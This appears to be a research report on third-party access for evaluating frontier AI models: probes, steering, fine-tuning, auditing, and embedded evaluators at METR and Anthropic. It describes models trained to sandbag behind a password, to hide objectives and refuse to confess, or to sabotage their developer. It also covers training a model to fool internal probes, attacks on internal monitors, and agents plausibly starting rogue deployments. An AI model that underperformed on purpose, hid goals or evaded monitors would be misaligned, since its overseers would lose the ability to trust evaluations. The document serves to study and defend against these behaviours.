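Steering tests whether a signal in the activations affects the model's behaviour. The evaluator averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. While the model writes, the evaluator replaces its activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. If this changes the model's behaviour, and adding a random vector of the same magnitude doesn't, the signal probably affects the behaviour.

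### What gradients and fine-tuning add

An evaluator with only query access has to search for a prompt that makes a model misbehave by trying changes one at a time. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about two million ways to change a single token. With gradients, the evaluator can estimate the effects of all these changes in one calculation and then try only the most promising. The estimates are rough, but the search covers far more possibilities for the same effort.

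An evaluator can check for a suppressed ability by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of a task and testing it on others. If its score jumps, the model probably had the ability already, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill. Longer training weakens this inference.

| Tool | Access it needs | Claim it can strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reading activations | The model was not deceiving anyone, or did not recognise the test |
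| Steering | Reading and changing activations | A particular internal signal does or does not affect behaviour |
| Gradient search | Gradients | The safeguards withstand a stated kind of attack |
| Fine-tuning | Changing weights, directly or through an interface | The model lacks an ability |

### Recovering knowledge that training was meant to remove

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues measured how much an evaluator misses by working only through prompts. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama 3 8B. The knowledge in this case was biology that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published model, making 65 in all. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through the prompt and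 six "tampering" attacks, which change activations or weights.

The scores below are for the best version from three of the methods, on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
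| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that the rerouted model was barely better than guessing, although it had kept nearly all the knowledge. Fine-tuning recovered such knowledge within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted fine-tuning better, but it impaired the model's fluency.

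On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack. Team members linked to the UK AI Security Institute also ran a private prompt attack that their co-authors had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Some of the prompt attacks also used gradients, so an evaluator with only query access would probably have recovered less than the table shows.

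The tampering score directly measures what an attacker could get from a model that anyone can download, but for a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, it is a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might get. Nobody in the study found a prompt that raised the rerouted model above 28%, so reporting only the tampering score of 66% would exaggerate the risk from such a product. An evaluator should publish both figures and say which attackers each applies to. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for running tampering attacks, also measures the model's general abilities afterwards, which shows whether an attack has simply damaged the model.

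### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, though two of them behaved oddly in ways meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

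The blue team had the weights throughout. In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, write prompts and train probes, but not fine-tune the models or use gradients. The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune.

After the first phase, the blue team had classified only one model correctly. It had flagged all three harmless models and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probes had given strong signs of deception in Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act. It had some reason for doubt, because the red team had taught the harmless model Baobab to overuse double negatives, which also set off the probes.

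In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that fine-tuning on one example would also have raised Oak's score by 35 points on the hacking tasks where it was underperforming.

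The same method raised Baobab's score on GPQA, the science benchmark, by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. It does support a higher estimate of what the model can do, and evaluators who only need that estimate don't have to determine why the first score was lower.

The results depended on the training examples. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve their scores and lowered many of them, so a reduced-safeguard version would not have exposed the sandbagging. Training Oak on other tasks did not restore its hacking ability either. Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous ability may therefore need permission to fine-tune on examples of the dangerous task.

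### When reading the internals added little

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result can't show how much the weights contributed, though it is often cited as evidence that evaluators need them.

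Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that replayed the game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

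Internal tools did worse in a larger comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

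| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automated openings that the model's answer must follow | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools didn't use activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained harder against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent wasted time on these false leads.

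An internal method clearly helped in one case. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But forcing the openings of the model's answers raised the number to 15.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. Writing the start of the model's answer for it revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Methods that used the model's internals usually helped too, but less. A model asked directly for the secret could refuse without using it in its computation, so the activations often held no trace of the secret.

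The best methods depended on control over the format of the conversation, including the ability to write the start of the model's answer or to drop the chat format. Many commercial interfaces don't allow this, so these results don't show that an ordinary user's access is enough. A developer could give evaluators this control without revealing any activations, which makes it a modest request.

The comparison may also reflect the investigator's skill more than the usefulness of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agents asked the model generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent, or a human specialist with more time, might have learned more from the same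 activations.

### How far evidence from open models applies to closed ones

Most of these experiments used Llama 3 or Gemma 2, open models from 2024 with 8 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). *TamperBench* estimates that the best open models are only several months behind closed ones. Newer open models would therefore be better stand-ins for closed models, though differences in ability are only part of the problem.

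The researchers planted the secrets with short, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear marks in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an early draft of their work, where internal methods looked unrealistically good on one set of models because the training data contained little besides the secret. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the internal methods became less effective. A behaviour that developed gradually during a commercial model's training might be harder still to find.

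The error could also be in the opposite direction. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform automatically, but Taylor and colleagues point out that if a model has to reason about when and how to underperform, its reasoning might reveal that it is doing so.

Fine-tuning may transfer poorly for practical reasons. Many commercial models reason at length in their own style, and training them on another model's answers could disrupt that reasoning and lower their scores. Tasks such as open-ended research may have no correct answer to train on. An evaluator could instead reward the model's better attempts, but that works only if someone can judge them reliably.

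Interpreting a model's internals also requires tools built for that model. Other groups had already published sparse autoencoders for the open models in these experiments. For a closed model, an evaluator would have to train one, which takes considerable time and computing power, or borrow the developer's.

### What a failed search leaves unproved

A deception probe that finds nothing may have been measuring the wrong thing. The blue team checked one probe by telling Oak to underperform. The probe's scores did not rise when the model sandbagged, so the team discarded it. Evaluators who report that a probe found no deception should also report a check like this, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the model was honest or the probe didn't work.

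Fine-tuning can also miss an ability if the evaluator trains on the wrong tasks. Taylor and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could perform well on whatever it recognises as training and keep underperforming elsewhere. The evaluator might then see higher scores on the training task and wrongly conclude that the sandbagging had stopped. Some of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed would also go undetected in any efficient search of the weights.

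Success rates on models with known secrets help readers judge roughly how much to trust a failed search. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in *AuditBench*, and suppose auditors never report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. On the hardest group of models, the agent succeeded in 22% of runs, averaged across tools. At that rate, one failed search would lower the estimate only to about 44%. On the easiest group, with the best tool, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs, and one failed search would lower the estimate to about 12%.

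Auditors sometimes report hidden behavior in models that have none, as the sandbagging game showed. *AuditBench* can't measure how often this happens, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. Tests of auditing methods therefore also need models without one.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an AI agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves. A clean result from the same audit is therefore some evidence that a new model is not an open saboteur, but much weaker evidence that it is not a secretive one.

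### Developers' objections and the available safeguards

Developers have serious reasons to limit deep access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The risks they list include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation ends.

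Charnock and colleagues describe some of these risks in more detail. Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, such as the width of its layers. Activations and gradients make reverse engineering easier and might let someone recover some of the weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or studies its filters learns how to defeat its safeguards, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. People who test models for several companies may accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising this access also takes staff time, and the staff may have no experience of it.

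Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. Some measures, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, confidentiality agreements and a single staff member who handles the evaluators' requests, are routine in other industries. Four others deal specifically with access to the model.

| Safeguard | How it protects the developer | Present limits |
|---|---|---|
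| Remote interface | The evaluator's tests run on the developer's servers, and the weights stay there | The results can still leak details of the design, and the evaluator can use only the operations on offer |
| On-site work | The evaluator uses the developer's machines under supervision | It takes staff time for vetting and supervision, and depends on the developer's consent |
| Secure enclave | A sealed area of a processor runs the test, so that neither side sees the other's secrets | Large computations are still inefficient, and everyone involved has to be online at once |
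| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves that it ran an agreed computation without revealing the weights | Large computations are costly, and the evaluator has to specify each one exactly |

A remote interface largely addresses the objection about theft, but not the one about reverse engineering. The developer could leak less by running the evaluator's probe itself and returning only the scores, but then the evaluator could not explore the activations for anything unexpected.

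The developer would also see the probe, and could train the next model not to trigger it. Earlier research had shown that models can learn to fool internal detectors this way, and Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from doing it. A secure enclave could in principle solve both problems by hiding the activations from the evaluator and the probe from the developer.

On-site work has recently become more practical. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called it "preferred but currently unfeasible". METR has since worked at OpenAI's offices, although it worked with records of the Hugging Face break-in rather than with weights.

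A remote evaluator also has to trust the developer to run the right model, a weakness that zero-knowledge proofs address. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. It then returns each answer with a proof that the answer came from weights matching that fingerprint. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. This could show that two evaluators tested the same version, but not that their tests were good.

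Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves and proofs will have to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Meanwhile, evaluators can request only the access they need. Hurel and colleagues distinguish access to read a model's internals from access to change them, and evaluators can request each separately. To train a probe, an evaluator needs activations for its own prompts, but not the weights or permission to change the model. For many fine-tuning tests, an interface that accepts training examples and returns answers from the resulting model would be enough.

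### Giving outside evaluators the developer's tools

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that outside evaluators should get the same access as a developer's own team unless the developer can justify an exception. The principle already has some basis in the EU's code of practice, which says a developer's in-house evaluators should have access to activations and gradients where appropriate.

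Parity with a company's own team would achieve little on its own if that team never examines its models' internals. Apollo therefore also proposes a minimum level of access for evaluations of whether people could lose control of an AI system: raw reasoning traces, activations, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and the relevant tools.

It also asks for "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let an evaluator switch on a steering method the developer has built. If, in its own safety tests, a company suppresses its model's awareness of being tested, outsiders could run their scenarios with the same suppression without receiving the weights or building the method from scratch. Apollo expects evaluators could do such sensitive work in isolated environments.

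Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from this access, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. An outsider with only query access can't check a developer's report that a model still behaved well after steering. With the same steering tool, the outsider could repeat the test and try new scenarios.

Apollo's argument for access to activations is less secure. Apollo argues that signals in activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in a model's output. That may be true of a probe the developer has never seen, but a probe shared with the developer is easier to train against. The developer's steering method might also be faulty. If it suppressed only some of the model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators using it would get the same misleading results as the developer. Evaluators therefore need enough access to build some of their own tools,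 and a way to keep those tools private.

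## Information held inside the company and evaluators who work there

An evaluator with the weights and all the developer's tools can still test only the model. Many published claims are about what the company's staff put into the training data, how they use and monitor the model, and what their own tests found. The evidence for these claims is mostly in company records. In 2026, some evaluators began working inside developers' offices, where they could read more of these records.

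### Claims that no test of the model can settle

Suppose a developer says it removed every text about a dangerous virus from the training data, and an evaluator finds that the model can't answer questions about the virus. That fits the claim, but the model could also have been trained on such texts without retaining them, or later training could have suppressed what it learned. If the model does answer correctly, it may have inferred the answers from harmless biology texts. Testing the model can sometimes refute the developer's claim, for example if the model reproduces a page from a paper on the virus, but can't confirm it.

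| Claim | Records that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The training data excluded a topic | The list of sources, the filter's code, and samples of what the filter kept and removed | The filter may have missed translations or unusual wording |
| Monitors cover all internal use | Access records for every internal copy of the model, matched against the monitors' logs | Someone may have run a copy outside the recorded systems |
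| No worse internal result exists | A register that the test software fills in automatically for every run | Staff may have run tests elsewhere or never written up a finding |
| An earlier checkpoint behaved well | Transcripts and incident reports from when staff were using it | The logs may have gaps, or nobody may have noticed the bad behaviour |

The wording of a claim determines how much internal information an evaluator needs. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that it filters training data to reduce personal information. Samples taken before and after filtering could support that claim. To support a claim that filtering excludes personal information, the evaluator would also need to know how much the filter misses. A filter that catches 99% of a million documents containing personal information would leave 10,000 in the training data.

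To check the claim about monitors, an evaluator could draw 300 sessions at random from the access records and look for each one in the monitors' logs. If all 300 are there, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the monitors missed no more than 1% of recorded sessions. The sample has to come from the access records, because a sample from the monitors' logs would contain only monitored sessions.

A monitor can cover every session and still miss misbehaviour, so evaluators also need to attack it. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and published the results in March 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which shows that monitors can miss misbehaviour, but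 not how often they do so in ordinary use.

An evaluator can test an earlier checkpoint if the company kept the weights, but needs the logs to find out what the checkpoint did when staff were using it.

The claim that no worse result exists is the hardest to support, because the evaluator needs reason to believe that the list of results is complete, and outsiders seldom have such a reason. Charnock and colleagues observe that external evaluators get limited information about models and often cannot verify it.

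### What a developer's word adds

An evaluator who can't see the records may instead get an attestation, which is a statement from the developer that something is true. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR reported that the answers made it more confident in its conclusions.

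An attestation is better evidence than silence, and how much better depends on how likely the company would be to sign a false one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has an internal result that conflicts with the evaluator's findings, and assumes that a company without such a result would always sign. If a company with a conflicting result would sign 5% of the time, the signature lowers the reader's estimate to about 1%. If it would sign half the time, the estimate falls to 11%, and if it would always sign, the estimate stays at 20%.

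A company can unknowingly sign a false statement, because the person who answers may not know what another team found. A true statement may also be too narrow to reveal an important result. For example, a company with an alarming internal result on biological weapons could truthfully attest that the result did not contradict an evaluator's findings about programming.

The checklist's exact wording therefore matters, and readers of METR's GPT-5 report did not get all of it. In a comment on the LessWrong forum, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted, including details and specific language about the checklist. He said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. METR had read the checklist when it reached those conclusions, but readers who hadn't could not judge for themselves how much the answers ruled out.

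A specific attestation also gives outsiders a statement they can show to be wrong if a contrary record comes to light later, which they wouldn't have if the company had said nothing. This works better when the evaluator asks the same questions each time. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire it had used earlier in the year, so it could see what had changed.

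Documents and interviews bring evaluators closer to verification. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents have an advantage over written answers because they weren't written for the evaluator. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026, drew on a draft of the company's own internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

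If the company chooses the documents, however, the evaluator still has to trust the company's selection. METR had this problem with the first transcripts it got from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. To verify a claim, the evaluator needs to decide which records to examine and have some independent way to tell whether any are missing.

### Risks that arise before a model goes on sale

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its launch. In January 2025, METR argued that this practice does not manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before the public can use them. A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, on machines that hold the company's code and perhaps the weights of other models. A thief could steal a model that the company never intended to sell. Testing in the last week before launch is too late to prevent harm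 from internal use or theft.

The final checkpoint may not show what happened earlier. If a developer finds that an early checkpoint deceived its users and trains it until the deception stops appearing, the final checkpoint may be honest or may only be better at hiding. A launch test might not distinguish these possibilities, but the history of training and incidents could help. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It would also examine whether internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress.

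Apollo Research goes further and wants outsiders to assess training runs. It accepts that developers know more about their own runs than an outsider could realistically learn, but argues that understanding how scheming emerges takes different skills from building models, and that these skills are not central to any developer's product. An outside group could pool these skills and spread the work across several companies. Apollo concedes that this would work only if such assessments became normal practice, since a single cooperative developer would not provide enough work to justify the investment.

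Launch tests are still useful despite these arguments. The version on sale is the right one to test for claims about what customers get, and a bad result before launch can change the decision to release the model.

### How evaluators moved inside in 2026

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies' internal use of AI rather than individual models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of whether a company is about to release something.

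METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. Tests of the models helped show what the agents could do, but METR also needed to know about the companies' security and monitoring to judge whether the companies would have caught a rogue deployment.

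The idea gained political backing on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, so evaluators' access still depends on what each company agrees to.

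On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said the aim was to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

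METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs to one of those categories. METR can tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

These terms are better than some METR accepted earlier in the year, and even better than those for a review it published five days after the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the work before the new arrangement.

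| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Four companies' internal models, raw reasoning traces and non-public information | Redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not block the report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning traces and answers to a questionnaire | Withhold approval of the post |
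| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, 5 November | A private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so |

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. OpenAI signed its own agreements with four assessors in November.

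### What METR learned from the private report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded a factor of two.

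METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" agreed with the company's central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well short of doubling its speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator who could only query the models would have had little basis for judging this dispute, because it was largely about how quickly the company was working.

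### Access is not yet evidence

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) five days before the accord. The article is about how to make sure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results.

Evaluators can examine only a tiny part of what a large developer records. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would read 12,000 in a month of 20 working days. Anthropic's search for hacking incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 40,000 times as many. Readers therefore learn little about what evaluators know from the statement "We had access to the transcripts." They learn more from "We drew 3,000 at random and found no attempt to disable a monitor," because they can work out that such attempts probably occur in fewer than one transcript in 1,000, if the reviewers would have noticed them.

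Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Someone who knows how to audit a company's procedures may not know how an alignment test can go wrong. These are good reasons for a developer to let in several kinds of evaluator, and for each evaluator to report what it looked for and how.

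But access is still necessary for many claims about a company. Better methods would not have let an outsider read Anthropic's private estimate.

### Independence when the company can end the arrangement

Evaluators who need a developer's goodwill may become reluctant to criticise it. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

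The right to leave silently is a more serious weakness. A company that disliked its private results could have withdrawn before approving any non-public information for publication, and readers would not have known why the company was missing. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others left. One commenter on METR's post said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

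METR's later work is evidence against the suspicion that it has already been captured. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February risk report. In an updated review, METR anticipated changes to the public report. The November disagreement over the early-warning threshold is further evidence. This evidence would be stronger if METR had not depended on the same company for its next round of access.

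Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition is easy to meet, but operational independence is harder for people who use the company's laptops, offices and internal tools. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. However, examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. By 15 December, Anthropic aims to have a proposal for government support of embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

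### Findings that readers cannot check

METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

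Readers therefore can't check METR's statement, much as METR couldn't check OpenAI's in 2025. METR has less reason than a developer to make the risk look small, so its statement should carry more weight. But another honest, careful group might have read the same documents and reached a different conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it.

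Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing evidence also makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator, because other scientists can judge the quality of the investigation. And it lets competitors learn from each other's safety work, which is difficult to share privately for social and legal reasons.

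Apollo sees more value in a bare conclusion. It argues that a third party can make a developer's claims more credible, without revealing any secrets, by reviewing the developer's sensitive internals and reporting only what it concluded. That works well for narrow factual questions. For example, an evaluator who has read the training code can say whether a company trained a model against its own reasoning traces, and readers lose little by not seeing the code. Cotra's argument is stronger for questions such as how much AI is speeding up research, where the answer depends on how the evaluator weighs conflicting evidence.

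Keeping evidence confidential also creates work for the evaluator's security staff. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Working on the developer's machines reduces this risk because less confidential information leaves the company, but it also makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

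Developers could let outsiders check more without publishing secrets. A second evaluator with the same access could read the redacted evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion. An independent person could also decide whether each redaction fits the agreed categories, which Anthropic now decides itself.

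## Time, permission to test and freedom to publish

An evaluator who has only three days can do little with deep access. Evaluators also need permission to run their tests, and the public may learn nothing from the results if the developer can block publication.

### What an evaluator can do in a week

According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. That is long enough to run public benchmarks and reuse existing prompts, but usually too short to design a new test, adapt an old one, build a harness suited to the model or repeat failed runs.

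More computing power only partly makes up for limited time, because people still have to read the results and work out what went wrong. Suppose a team needs four working days to write a new test, run it, discover that the scoring software is faulty and fix it. The team couldn't finish this cycle in three days, but could complete it five times in 20 working days.

A short window does much more harm to a claim that a model can't do something than to a claim that it can.

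Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and launched the model on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list published by miclchen, includes some testing windows for later models. To compile it, miclchen used an AI model to search system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked the results.

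| What they tested | Evaluator | Published window |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |
| Four companies' internal models, February to March 2026 | METR | One month |

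Many evaluators never publish how much time they had, so these figures may not be typical. METR's month was for its Frontier Risk Report, not for a launch test.

The UK institute used its three days with Opus 4.6 to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. In the system card, Anthropic quotes the institute's finding of no sabotage "on our task suite", along with its warning that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and no other routes to harm. The finding is valid because it is limited to what three days of testing could support.

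Apollo had access to the same model at about the same time. As described earlier, it gave no verdict, partly because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested, but also because time was short. Apollo thought further experiments might have produced useful evidence but expected them to take a long time to develop. With more time, it might have had something to report.

Developers have reasons to keep testing windows short. Longer ones can delay a launch and occupy the staff who supervise evaluators, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. Evaluators can deal with these changes by doing most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeating a small part of it on the final one. The UK institute mainly tested a snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

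### Why access should continue after launch

If evaluators can keep using the same model after launch, they can finish work that didn't fit into the testing period. The results will come too late to affect the launch, but evaluators can still use them to correct a published claim.

Other groups also need access to the model to repeat a test. Charnock and colleagues add that developers find it harder to publish only their best runs when outsiders can rerun the tests. Suppose a company runs a test 20 times, gets scores between 60% and 80%, and announces 80%. An outsider who reran the test on the same version would soon notice that the model usually scores lower.

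Stable access also allows fair comparisons over time. If an evaluator develops a better test of deception next year, it must run that test on both this year's model and the new one to show that the new one deceives people less. If the developer has withdrawn the older model, the evaluator has to rely on its scores from an older test, which may have measured something slightly different.

All of this requires the developer to preserve the tested configuration, but not to keep selling it. The developer could store the weights and load them when an evaluator asks, which would also keep an old version with weak safeguards away from the public.

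### Permission to test a product on sale

Anyone with an account can query a commercial model, but the terms of service may forbid the queries that a safety test requires. In 2024, researchers reviewed the policies, access and enforcement practices of seven leading developers of generative AI. Their summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), reports that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection for outside research. For example, researchers could not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security without breaking the rules. Those who did risked losing their accounts and, in principle, facing legal action.

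Many of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to people studying safety.

The group proposed a "safe harbor", a commitment by developers to protect researchers who test their systems in good faith. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Many companies already offer similar protection to security researchers who look for flaws in traditional software, and the US Department of Justice provides legal safeguards for them.

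A safe harbour for AI would have to protect researchers' accounts as well as shield them from lawsuits, because a company can end a study by suspending an account. But a researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon looks just like a criminal making the same request. Developers could ask researchers to register beforehand, but they could then treat those researchers' traffic differently. They could instead let researchers appeal against a ban afterwards, which keeps the test realistic, though the ban still interrupts it.

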